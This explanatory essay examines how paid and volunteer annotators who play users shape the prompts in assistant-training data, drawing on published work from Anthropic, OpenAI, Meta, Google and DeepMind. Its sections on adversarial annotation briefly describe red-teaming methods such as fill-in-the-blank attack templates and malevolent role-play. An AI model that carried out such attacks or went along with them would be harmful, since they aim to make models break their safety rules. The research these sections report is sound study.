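# How annotators playing users shape the dialogues collected for assistant training

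## How an annotator comes to play the user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model that continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to answer requests, partly on data from annotators. Annotators are people, paid or volunteer, who write messages to a model or judge its replies to produce this data. Research papers also call them crowdworkers, contractors, labelers or raters. An annotator who writes messages stands in for a real user, someone who talks to a chatbot for their own purposes, and so has to think of something to ask. Dialogue-system researchers have long studied whether annotators ask what real users would ask, and whether any gap carries over into the finished system. In 2007, they were already comparing hired and real callers to a telephone bus-timetable service.

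### One session

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes annotation sessions at the AI company Anthropic. The annotator opens a chat window and types a task, a question or a message on any topic of interest. One example in Anthropic's guidance to annotators is a request for advice on introducing a new dog to the family cat. Two replies appear, and the annotator picks the more helpful and honest one and marks how strongly they prefer it. Only that reply stays in the conversation, and the annotator writes a follow-up, perhaps that the cat now hides under the bed. The record does not show whether the annotator actually owns a dog. Two more replies then appear and the process repeats, typically producing about four comparisons per conversation.

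The conversation continues from the reply the annotator chooses, so each choice also affects the rest of the conversation. In a second version of the task, Anthropic had annotators try to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful of the two. Those conversations got worse as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations tended to get better.

Meta used nearly the same loop for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt (one message to the model from the user's side) and then chose between replies from two variants of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process in which annotators graded their preference on four levels, then improved the winning reply by editing it or telling the model what to fix. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released 233,319 comparisons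 from annotators in five countries. The dataset builds on a method in which one model writes several deliberately different replies at once.

### From choices to a trained assistant

The stored choices are preference data: for each prompt, a record of which reply the annotator took and which they passed over. Developers use them to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. For a pair of replies, training the reward model means making this quantity small:

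$$-\,E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the reply the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $r_\theta$ is the score. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, so a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that an annotator would pick the higher-scoring reply. $E$ is the average over the dataset $D$.

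The last stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Leaving out an optional term that mixes in ordinary text, the quantity to be made large is

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

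where $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the assistant in training and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for straying too far from that starting point. Annotators are absent from this stage, since the reward model now does the judging.

Both formulas average over prompts, so a kind of request that makes up a tenth of the prompts gets roughly a tenth of the weight, and a kind that never occurs gets none. A dataset's prompt distribution is which kinds of requests occur in it and how often. An annotator who chats with a model therefore provides both judgments about replies and a sample of what people supposedly want from an assistant. Either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, an annotator might judge every reply about the dog and the cat perfectly, but the dataset might still contain far too many requests about pets.

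How much this matters depends on how well training generalises. The evidence from InstructGPT is somewhat reassuring. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, even though over 96% of its data was in English. But their labelers also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, 78% and 79% of the time respectively. They attributed this partly to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering, which academic collections favour, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The models differed in training method as well as prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the prompts account for.

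Bai and colleagues found that their reward scores matched annotators' choices well, so a high reward should mean that people who use the model will like it, provided those people "are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn certain common human preferences when the available replies never expressed them, however many people chose among those replies. Training might be limited in a similar way when annotators never make certain requests, though Zhang and colleagues varied only the replies in their experiments.

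### Where the prompts come from

Live writing, as in the Anthropic and Llama 2 sessions, is only one way to get prompts, but it ensures that the judge knows what the request meant. It is also nearly unavoidable for long conversations, because somebody has to answer the chosen reply in real time, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026). Lambert also passes on a doubt, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, that people who judge replies to their own messages may reward the one that agrees with them, which is a reason to have somebody else do the judging.

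Annotators can also write prompts in advance, without talking to a model. OpenAI did this to get InstructGPT started, because people rarely sent plain instructions to the earlier GPT-3 models. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers for three kinds of prompts. For some, labelers made up arbitrary tasks, aiming for variety. For others, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples. For the rest, they wrote prompts in their own words to fit uses that applicants had named when joining the waiting list for OpenAI's service.

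A developer with customers can take the prompts from them instead. Most of InstructGPT's prompts, including all of the roughly 31,000 used in the reinforcement-learning stage, came from people using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. None came from customers' finished products, so some of these users were presumably just testing. Labelers then judged replies to messages other people had written, so they had to infer what the writer wanted. They skipped a prompt when the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labeler's reading may differ from the user's intention.

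Public logs of real users' conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, make the same approach possible outside the big companies. NVIDIA took the prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and filtered out those that looked unsafe. It required three to five annotators to judge each sample. For longer conversations, its researchers regenerated the model's earlier replies and showed annotators only the new ones, so a user's follow-up can respond to a reply that has been replaced.

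Finally, a model can write the prompts, which Lambert lists among the standard uses of synthetic data. It generates new prompts from seed examples or alters existing ones. If annotators invented the seeds, the model may repeat the seeds' peculiarities across many new prompts. A user simulator writes the user's whole side of a conversation. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated dialogues with real ones and warns that studies relying on a simulator can reach false conclusions if it misses how people behave.

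The mix of these sources used to train the leading assistants of 2026 is mostly unknown. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Meta's documentation for Llama 4 says little more than that classifiers help "select high-quality prompts and responses". Lambert reports that models now write most of the example answers that assistants learn from, but that writing prompts remains one of the main jobs for people. Those prompts, in Lambert's words, "dictate the training distribution of topics for the model". Lambert also reports that frontier laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The collections that outsiders can examine date mostly from 2022 to 2024, so the evidence on annotators' habits is largely limited to that period.

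### An invented need and a real one

*Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) defines real users as people who personally need what a system offers and set their own goals. They live with the consequences of a bad answer. A pet owner who gets bad advice, for example, may end up with a fight between their dog and cat, and will come back to complain or go elsewhere. Real users stop when they have what they wanted or give up on getting it. An annotator playing a user has to invent the need, loses nothing if the advice is wrong, and stops when the task is done.

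Eskenazi and colleagues give an example from a transcript of a restaurant-finding system. A paid user asked for Eritrean food. The system misunderstood and asked them to confirm that any kind of food would do, and they said yes. To illustrate the point, the researchers made up a plausible second version in which a real user objects and explains what Eritrean food is like.

Other papers make the same complaint in general terms. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) warns that hired speakers may not share the intentions and motivations of a system's intended users. *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* (2024) lists "fabricated user needs" among the faults of dialogue data produced by crowdworkers or AI.

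*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) discusses a case that offers firmer evidence. VQA, a well-known dataset of questions about pictures, was motivated partly by the needs of blind people, but its questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to stump a smart robot. When another project, VizWiz, collected pictures and questions from blind people themselves, the questions were more conversational and sometimes incomplete. They nearly always began with "what", and 21% of them required reading text in the picture. Models built for VQA's questions struggled with those from VizWiz. But the crowdworkers differed from the blind users in several ways at once. They could see, they had different instructions and pictures, and they didn't need the answers.

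People who call without a real need don't always cut the conversation short. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) had 39 recruits call a Pittsburgh bus timetable line about assigned journeys, and compared 102 of their calls with 200 calls from the public. The recruits' calls were longer, with more turns and more words per turn, and got a result more often (80.7% of calls against 67%). Real callers interrupted more, asked for help more, and tended to open with the number of a bus they already knew, while recruits often started with a place on their assigned journey. The proportions of questions, answers and confirmations were similar in the two sets. The recruits sat in a quiet laboratory and were paid for their time, with no bonus for finishing, which may be why they were so patient.

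The line between annotators and real users is not always clear. An annotator whose instructions allow any topic may ask about something they really want to know. Eskenazi and colleagues saw paid testers come back to a system later, unpaid, because they had found it useful, and counted those visits as real use.

### What the difference would predict

If annotators invent the user's need, four things should follow. These are still hypotheses, and for at least two of them the opposite could plausibly be true.

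An annotator playing the user will probably make different requests from a real user. A real request often arises from the user's circumstances and comes with something like a half-finished letter or a broken program. An annotator who needs an idea in the next minute is more likely to choose something easy to think of and type, or something the instructions have just mentioned. De Vries and colleagues found that users in MultiWOZ, a scripted dataset of restaurant and hotel dialogues, copied the wording of their assignment straight into the chat.

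The persona, the kind of user an annotator presents, will probably shift too. An annotator who invents a need has to either invent a person who has it or draw on their own life. Invented people could fill the data with stock characters, while annotators who draw on their own lives could fill it with the concerns of people who do annotation work.

Annotators probably choose shorter, easier or more repetitive tasks, because a quick request finishes the job sooner and they run out of ideas. Bai and colleagues note that paying their workers per task "incentivized quicker conversations". But the bus callers' patience suggests that this depends on what annotators have to do before they can stop, and on whether they are paid by the task or by the hour.

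The prediction about topic drift, the movement of a conversation away from its original request, is the least certain. An annotator has no problem to return to, so a conversation that must run for several turns could wander. A script would have the opposite effect. In MultiWOZ, users completed each reservation before starting the next and never went back to change a restaurant booking because of a train booking. Real users may also wander a good deal if they use one chat window for a whole afternoon's errands.

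## What annotators are told to ask and whom they are told to play

Developers give annotators very different amounts of direction. Some let them ask about anything, some name a kind of task, and a few say what the conversation has to achieve. Annotators with an open instruction request whatever comes to mind, while many annotators with the same specific instruction write variations on the developer's idea. The developers' own descriptions, mostly from 2022 to 2024, include examples of both and give a fair idea of which kind of user the annotator had to play.

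### Writing for customers who did not exist yet

OpenAI's labelers wrote InstructGPT's first prompts because GPT-3's users rarely sent instructions. In one sample prompt from Ouyang and colleagues, a user who wanted names from GPT-3 typed "Baby name ideas for a boy" and started a numbered list with Alfred and Theo for the model to continue, whereas a user of InstructGPT could just ask for a list.

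For a prompt with worked examples, which OpenAI called few-shot, a labeler might write the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet", then several tweets with the right answer for each. OpenAI could turn K of these pairs into K training examples, each using one pair as the question and the other K − 1 as demonstrations. One person's idea about tweets could therefore appear in many long prompts. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for the supervised stage, in which the model learns from example answers, but the number of separate ideas behind those prompts must have been a good deal smaller.

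The user-based prompts, which drew on the waiting-list applications, came closest to real demand, but they reflected it only indirectly. To keep the applicants anonymous, OpenAI had a separate labeler read a list of applications and write vague, high-level tasks that left out anything specific to one applicant. Labelers then wrote prompts to fit those tasks. If a veterinary clinic had applied to sort its emails by urgency, for example, the first labeler might reduce this to "sort messages by urgency", and the second might invent five messages to an imaginary office. The prompt would still reflect a real use, but it would lose the clinic's abbreviations, the messages from panicking pet owners and the emails that fit no category. The applicants were also describing planned uses, since they did not yet have access.

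OpenAI used this material to train the first InstructGPT model, which it released in beta in early 2021. Customers could then supply instructions themselves, and they wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts (80%) used to train the reward model. Labelers wrote the rest. InstructGPT is therefore a poor example of an assistant trained mainly on invented requests. Labelers may still have influenced the customers' prompts indirectly, because customers were writing to a model trained on the labelers' material and presumably repeated whatever worked.

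OpenAI also filtered the customers' prompts, removing those that began with the same long stretch of text and keeping no more than about 200 from any one organisation. This stopped a single company's template from filling the dataset, but the counts no longer match how often customers sent each request. OpenAI also dropped training prompts that contained personally identifying information, which protects people's privacy but probably removes many of the requests most closely tied to somebody's own situation.

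Labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts, which came mostly from customers, as containing sensitive content, compared with 0.9% of the supervised set, which labelers mostly wrote themselves. The difference suggests that labelers left out some sensitive subjects, which people may well avoid when they have to make up a task at work. The figures are rough, though, because OpenAI changed its labels during the project and did not apply every label to every prompt. The repeated few-shot examples could also have lowered the supervised set's figure.

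### How a suggestion can become a cluster

Anthropic's basic instruction for its helpfulness data was almost completely open-ended. The longer guidance that Bai and colleagues describe added two worked examples, one about a new dog and a cat and the other a request for the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta. The examples were meant to teach workers how to judge replies, but they also gave all the workers the same picture of a normal conversation, in which a private person asks about an everyday matter.

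Anthropic generally discouraged repetition and chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. This probably made the data more varied, but not necessarily more representative of real use. A real user may ask for a dinner recipe every evening, while an annotator who did the same would look lazy and might turn to more unusual topics instead. Bai and colleagues noted that workers who had done the task many times might have tended towards "more esoteric interactions".

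Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its roughly 30 select workers a Slack message suggesting things to try. The left column below lists the suggestions for the helpfulness task. The other two columns are inferences about how each suggestion would affect the data and how a real request might differ.

| Suggestion to workers | Likely cluster in the data | A real request of this kind |
|---|---|---|
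| Take text from the internet and have it rewritten, for example as exactly two bullet points or all in capitals | Public articles and forum posts, with demands that are easy to check at a glance | The user's own draft, and a vague wish that it sounded better |
| Ask "Who are you?" or "Do you have a family?" and encourage the model to admit that it is an AI | Nearly identical questions, with the admission as the preferred reply | A passing question, or one from somebody who is honestly unsure |
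| Paste in a long document, such as a Wikipedia article, and ask about it | Encyclopedia articles and questions about facts stated in them | A lease or a report that the user hasn't read |
| Ask for a very short or a very long answer | Requests that spell out the length | Often no mention of length at all |
| Have something written one paragraph at a time, or ask for specific edits | Conversations that move forward in regular steps | Edits prompted by whatever the user disliked in the last draft |
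| Ask for help with something that only looks bad, such as making an angry email friendly | Rude messages composed for the occasion | An email from an actual quarrel, to a person the user knows |

A suggestion can noticeably affect the totals even if each worker follows it only a few times. Suppose each of the 30 workers started five conversations by asking the model who it was. At about four comparisons per conversation, that would make 600 comparisons. Anthropic's last batch of helpfulness data, collected over about five weeks, contained 22,000, so one line of a Slack message would account for nearly 3% of a batch that size. These numbers are only an illustration, but Anthropic has published its helpfulness data, so anyone can search it for the real ones.

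The message may still have helped workers who had run out of ideas write more varied requests, and it told them to feel free to try anything similar. Anthropic included some items because it wanted a model that would admit to being an AI, and examples that would help separate harmful requests from ones that merely look harmful. The clusters are misleading only if someone later takes the number of such requests in the dataset as a sign of how often people make them.

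### Variety and rising difficulty at Meta

Meta asked Llama 2's annotators to compare two replies at a time, mainly because this let it collect the widest range of prompts. Choosing between two replies is quick, which presumably left the annotators more time for writing prompts. Meta gathered over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It asked for relatively simple prompts at first, and later for more complex ones that would teach the model new skills.

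Some evidence suggests that annotators did as Meta asked. Meta's reward model gave lower scores to replies to the later prompts, which Meta took as a sign that the prompts had become harder. That seems plausible, but the scores might also have fallen because the prompts were less like those the reward model was trained on. Meta also deliberately collected more conversations with several turns, but the average number of turns was about the same in the last batch (4.3) as in the first (4.4), after dipping to 3.6 in the eighth. The average example nearly doubled in length, from 547 to 1,008 tokens (pieces of words), partly because the replies grew longer.

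With a schedule like this, the requests get harder as the model improves. Most people's problems don't get harder because a company has trained a better chatbot. Real users may try more ambitious things once they hear that a model has improved, but they will also keep asking easy questions, which a developer looking for weaknesses has little reason to keep collecting.

Annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer for Llama 2's 27,540 supervised examples. Meta asked them not to write prompts that promoted crime, danger or abuse, or that contained sexually explicit material. Reviewers then corrected small spelling and grammar mistakes and approved only examples that had none left. If they did this to the prompts as well as the answers, they would have removed the typos and half-sentences that real users type.

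For Llama 3, Meta again made prompts more complex after each round and aimed them at areas where the model lagged. In mathematics, it classified the skills involved and asked people to write questions on those the model was bad at. For tool use, such as running code, annotators began with single requests, moved on to dialogues, and finished with data analysis that took several steps. For very long documents, Meta relied little on annotators because reading the documents was so tedious, and had earlier versions of Llama 3 generate most of the examples. As a result, annotators hardly ever played a user who wants help with a hundred-page report, though such users are easy to imagine.

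### Fixed lengths and ready-made users

For one collection of 6,400 dialogues for LaMDA, a Google conversational model from before ChatGPT, crowdworkers could talk about any topic, but each dialogue had to last between 14 and 30 turns, according to *LaMDA* (2022). A question about getting red wine out of a carpet doesn't need 14 turns, so crowdworkers had to choose a subject that would last or change the subject when it ran out.

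Two further collections gave the crowdworkers more of a role. For about 8,000 safety dialogues of 5 to 10 turns, Google asked for some conversations "of natural form", some that touched on sensitive topics, and some that tried to make the model break its safety rules. For another 4,000 dialogues, it asked crowdworkers to steer the conversation towards looking for information, but didn't give them anything to find out. A real information seeker usually has a reason for wanting the answer, which determines when an answer is good enough.

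LaMDA itself could also improvise a character. Google did not require evidence for remarks like "I baked three cakes last week", because they were part of the character. Some crowdworkers may therefore have chatted with it as they would with a new acquaintance. A developer might learn much more from those conversations about small talk than about what people want from an assistant.

DeepMind went further with Sparrow, a dialogue model that could search the web for evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe a preference task in which annotators wrote none of the user's messages. A language model proposed several possible next messages for the user by continuing a sample dialogue that the researchers had written to demonstrate good behaviour. The annotator picked the best message, then chose among the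 assistant's replies in the same way.

Annotators who choose among user messages proposed by a model don't have to invent anything, but it's not obvious what makes one user message better than another. They might pick the clearest or most interesting message, whereas real users' messages may be neither. The range of requests also depends on what the model proposes. If it never writes a message from a confused or hurried user, annotators can't select one for the data.

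In Sparrow's other task, participants wrote the messages themselves. DeepMind showed each participant one of its rules for the model, such as a rule against offering financial advice, and told them to hold a conversation that would lead the model to break it. The same participant then judged whether it had. Someone given the financial rule will naturally talk about money, so the list of rules also served as a rough list of topics.

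### What later documentation adds

Developers have published much less about this since 2022. *Decoding Alignment* reviews the reports and system cards for six model families up to August 2025. It finds nothing further on how OpenAI selected prompts for GPT-4 and its successors, or on how Anthropic selected them after its 2022 paper. For Gemini 1.5, Google wrote only that it sourced prompts while "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases".

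Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 states that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, who choose between outputs, rate them against various criteria and test the model for vulnerabilities. The documentation for Claude 4, from May 2025, has a similar statement. Instructions written for workers on such platforms need not appear in a report about the model, so their absence from these reports is weak evidence about what annotators now receive. It is also unsafe to assume that annotators in 2026 still get something like Anthropic's old Slack message.

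According to Meta's description of Llama 3, linguists and native speakers wrote prompts in languages other than English, mostly open-ended ones meant to represent real uses. Their work made up only 2.4% of the multilingual examples in the supervised stage. The rest came from existing language datasets, translated reasoning problems and the model's own answers to prompts written by people.

### Four kinds of user

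These instructions seldom assign the annotator a character explicitly, but imply one through the task. Most of the roles fall into four types, although the annotators who picked Sparrow's user messages from a list don't really fit any of them.

#### Oneself

Anthropic's helpfulness task and LaMDA's open conversations let annotators speak as themselves. This is the most natural of the four roles and can produce genuine questions, but usually nothing in the annotator's life has prompted them. Somebody who wants to fly from Dallas to Atlanta has dates and a budget, and may have already looked at two airlines. Anthropic's guidance recommended a reply in which the assistant admits that it can't look up current prices, suggests a search engine and gives a rough estimate. A real traveller might then close the chat and search, but an annotator partway through a task has to think of something else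 to say.

Annotators also have only their own lives to draw on, and there may be few annotators. For instance, none of the 28 select workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey was over 54, so if one of them asked about living on a pension, they were probably asking for a parent or imagining the situation.

#### An invented customer

OpenAI's user-based prompts required labelers to write as a customer they knew only from a vague description. Llama 3's annotators sometimes had to invent both the customer and the product. To test whether the model would follow its instructions, Meta asked them to write a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and then chat with the model as a user. One example prompt sets up a meal-planning assistant for a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers, and covers leftovers, the budget and what to do if the user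 is not feeling inspired.

It's a thoughtful example, and whoever wrote it may well have cooked for such a family. But the person who wrote the assistant's rules is also its first user and knows what it is supposed to do. A parent who found it in an app wouldn't know this, and might ask it for help with homework, or find out on Tuesday that one of the teenagers has become a vegetarian. A company selling the app would learn about these things from the complaints of real customers, since invented customers don't make any.

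Labelers also played the customer when they judged outputs. For borderline cases in InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told them to ask which output they "would rather receive from a customer assistant" helping with the task. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but a real customer would also know what the output was for, and could see that a well-written product description was useless because it was too long for its space on the website.

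#### A domain expert

Experts can handle requests that ordinary annotators can neither write nor check. The people who wrote mathematics questions for Llama 3 had to know the subject, and native speakers can avoid the stiffness of translated prompts. But an expert who writes a question for somebody else tends to write a good one, which includes the information needed for the answer, leaves out most of what isn't needed, and has an answer the expert already knows or can recognise.

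Professionals using an assistant at work are often in a worse position. An engineer may have a log file, two theories and a colleague's undocumented script, and may ask about the wrong one. People without expertise also ask about technical subjects, and they may not know the right word for their problem. Experts could imitate these users, but they would first have to set aside much of their own knowledge.

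Asking professionals to bring tasks from their jobs should narrow this gap, since the files and constraints would be real, but it wouldn't close it completely. Confidentiality would rule out some of the most typical material or force people to remove sensitive details first. They would also tend to choose finished tasks that they could explain to an outsider, so they would already know how the work had turned out.

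#### An adversary

Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepMind all asked annotators to try to make a model behave badly. This role gives annotators a clear aim, so they don't have to invent a need in the same way. But they succeed as soon as the model produces something that breaks the rules, whether or not the answer is useful. Someone who wanted to do harm would care whether the answer worked, and might come back the next day to ask about a step that hadn't.

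Many more people run into a safety rule without meaning to. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant wants financial advice and doesn't care whether Sparrow is allowed to give it. They have money and a friendship at stake and a deadline to meet, and a refusal may hurt or annoy them. A participant who is trying to make the model break the rule has none of these concerns, so their conversation is a poor guide to how a model should gently refuse someone who does.

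Researchers also decide how much of the data comes from annotators playing adversaries. Anthropic's first dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from the adversarial task, nearly half the total. The next had about 52,000 and 2,000, and the last had no adversarial comparisons. These proportions followed Anthropic's research plans and don't show how common adversaries are among an assistant's actual users.

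## How pay, fatigue and a few prolific workers shape the requests

Annotators are given instructions on what to ask, but pay affects how long they spend thinking about it. Many earn a fixed sum per task, so they earn more per hour by finishing sooner. Short requests on familiar subjects are the quickest to write, and the replies are usually the quickest to compare. Developers' reports and journalists' interviews include several examples of annotators responding to this incentive, but it is much harder to work out how many do.

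### What a quick conversation is worth

Suppose a company pays $2 for a four-turn conversation (both numbers are invented). One annotator asks for a banana bread recipe and then for variations on it. Another looks up a new topic each time. A third pastes in the lease on their own flat, asks what happens if they move out early, and checks the replies against the lease.

| Request | Minutes per conversation | Conversations per hour | Hourly earnings at $2 per conversation | Hourly earnings at a fixed $18 |
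|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and variations | 6 | 10 | $20 | $18 |
| New topic each time | 10 | 6 | $12 | $18 |
| The annotator's own lease | 20 | 3 | $6 | $18 |

With a fee per conversation, the annotator with the recipes earns more than three times as much as the one with the lease. An hourly wage pays all three annotators the same, so nobody loses money by bringing a difficult problem.

Companies can also refuse to pay for poor work. If $p$ is the fee, $a$ is the share of conversations the company accepts and $t$ is the number of minutes each one takes, then

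$$\text{earnings per hour} = \frac{60\,p\,a}{t}$$

Even if the company rejected 40% of the recipe conversations as too simple and accepted every conversation about the lease, a worker would still earn $12 an hour from recipes and $6 from the lease. The company would have to reject more than 70% of the recipe conversations for the lease to pay better.

An hourly wage removes the incentive to hurry, but quick requests still make up a larger share of the dataset than of the working time. If the three annotators each worked for an hour, they would produce 19 conversations, and the 10 about recipes would take a third of the time but make up over half of the data.

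Anthropic's actual prices were close to these. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected 38,961 attempts to make its models misbehave. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, it paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which came to $15 to $19. On Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, it paid $20 an hour. An MTurk worker who finished three sets an hour would have earned $22.50 to $28.50, but an Upwork worker would have earned no more by working faster. Anthropic asked for four turns per conversation but didn't strictly enforce this, so MTurk workers could also save time by stopping early.

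Hourly workers may have other reasons to hurry. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper report on people who rate Google's AI products. Their pay starts at $16 an hour, and several complained of "tighter and tighter deadlines". In a first-person account from October 2025 in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, an annotator describes timed tasks in which anyone who ran out of time could lose hours of work and the pay for it. A supervisor told this annotator that their quality was high but the company was unhappy with their speed. Neither account mentions people choosing easier requests as a result, though that would be an obvious way to cope.

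Some quality checks could also favour easy topics. Anthropic tried having annotators review one another's conversations, and Bai and colleagues found that annotators who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better reply was harder to identify. Anthropic decided these scores were a poor guide and relied on spot checks of annotators' writing instead. A company that gave more work to annotators with high agreement scores would reward easy topics, probably without realising it.

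### A few people wrote most of the data

Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, so one person's interest in gardening could easily raise the share of conversations about it. Anthropic chose its select MTurk workers from this prolific group, so a slow worker who wrote excellent conversations might never have been considered.

Roughly half of the select workers came from MTurk and half from Upwork, and they were paid in the same two ways as workers in the adversarial project. In a typical week, the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons and the Upwork workers 15–20%. The average MTurk worker therefore produced roughly four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker.

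Bai and colleagues say this happened because the fee per task encouraged quicker conversations and because MTurk workers tended to take on more work. The weekly shares don't show how much each reason contributed. If MTurk workers put in twice as many hours, for example, they would still have produced between two and three times as many comparisons per hour. If they put in five times as many hours, the difference in speed might nearly disappear. Bai and colleagues also found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms such as Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

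The adversarial data came from a larger group, but it was also concentrated. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attempts. Those 50 averaged around 620 attempts each, and the others averaged fewer than 30.

A few people can supply much of a dataset even when nobody is paid. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that collected conversations for training open models. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that over 13,500 people took part, yet a small number of heavy contributors supplied a significant share of the data. Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards instead of pay. In the project's survey, 89.1% of respondents identified as male, and their median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues think the most active volunteers' values and interests are probably over-represented. They suggest giving people a random Wikipedia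 page as a topic. This would probably widen the range of subjects, but few people come to a chatbot to discuss a randomly chosen topic.

A dataset from a few people can still be good enough for some purposes. Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed their results to account for the most prolific workers and found that their main comparisons between models hardly changed. But they also noticed gaps in what workers had tried. Nobody had asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. The instructions hadn't mentioned code, so the workers may not have thought of it. The published dataset also had no attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, although Anthropic's own researchers had succeeded that way. More attempts from the same 50 people might not have helped much.

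### One sentence, many requests

Some of the adversarial workers produced attacks very efficiently by writing a sentence with two blanks and putting new words in the blanks each time. Ten words for the first blank and twenty for the second would give 200 attacks, worth $300 to $380 at Anthropic's prices if each one passed as a separate conversation. Ganguli and colleagues considered this data low quality and attributed it to how the workers were paid, since people on MTurk earn more by completing tasks faster.

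They did not count how many attacks came from such templates. Templates are also especially attractive in adversarial work, because the worker only needs the model to say something bad. In Anthropic's helpfulness task, staff read samples of people's work, so they would probably have noticed someone reusing the same sentence with two words changed.

Bai and colleagues suspected that experienced workers drifted towards esoteric subjects. Such a drift is also compatible with the incentive to be quick. An annotator could ask for limericks about lighthouse keepers, Byzantine tax collectors and sea cucumbers, changing the subject each time but still requesting a few lines of verse that take seconds to read. Counting the subjects in a dataset of such requests would overstate the variety of its tasks.

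### Running out of things to ask

Dzieza (2023), a journalist, interviewed more than two dozen annotators for *AI Is a Lot of Work*. One, whom he calls Anna, lived in Texas and spent her days talking to DeepMind's Sparrow and choosing between its replies. She earned about $14 an hour, plus bonuses for high productivity. She enjoyed the work and had discussed science-fiction novels, mathematical paradoxes, children's riddles and television with the model. But on some days, she told Dzieza, "I literally have no idea what on earth to ask it now."

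To have something to say, Anna searched Google for interesting topics and wrote them in a notebook. Two pages of notes might last her seven hours. This probably kept her conversations varied, but a topic that somebody looks up for that reason isn't a problem they need to solve. She was also in a Slack room with 1,500 people on the same project. If many of them searched for interesting topics too, they may well have found the same lists.

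Another of Dzieza's interviewees could talk to a chatbot about anything and judge its replies by any criteria she liked. She often used subjects that had come up in conversation with her seven-year-old daughter, such as the largest dinosaur, or asked for a story about a tiger. Her daughter may have wanted to know about the dinosaur, but in the data it would appear to be an adult's own basic question.

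A third, whom Dzieza calls Lewis, often earned around $30 an hour. His work included devising complicated scenarios to trick chatbots and discussing scientific topics so technical that he had to do extensive research first. He found it satisfying, and the better pay may have made difficult requests worthwhile for him, but he couldn't work for more than four hours at a stretch without risking exhaustion and mistakes.

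A survey of OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers gives a milder picture of the work. It was voluntary, and 19 labelers replied. Six agreed that the task was repetitive, seven disagreed and six were neutral. All but one found it enjoyable and engaging. The labelers also ranked replies to other people's prompts, so their answers are not specifically about inventing requests.

OpenAssistant's volunteers liked writing opening prompts so much that the project had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. When Kilcher and colleagues released the data, 52,159 prompts still had no reply, compared with 10,968 completed sets of conversations. Unlike Anna, who had a whole working day to fill, a volunteer could write down one good idea and leave.

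### A year of hourly and per-conversation work

The most detailed comparison of two pay arrangements comes from IBM. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) followed two groups of professional annotators from May 2024 to May 2025. Seven internal annotators worked for IBM at an hourly wage, and forty external annotators worked through an outside company for a fee per accepted conversation.

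Both groups wrote a user's questions to an assistant that looks up passages in a collection of documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They also had to check the passages, search for better ones and correct the assistant's answers, so a turn took them much longer than a turn in an ordinary chat.

| Average per conversation | Internal (hourly wage) | External (fee per conversation) |
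|---|---|---|
| Turns in the pilot | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Turns in the main phase | 7.6 | 4.2 |
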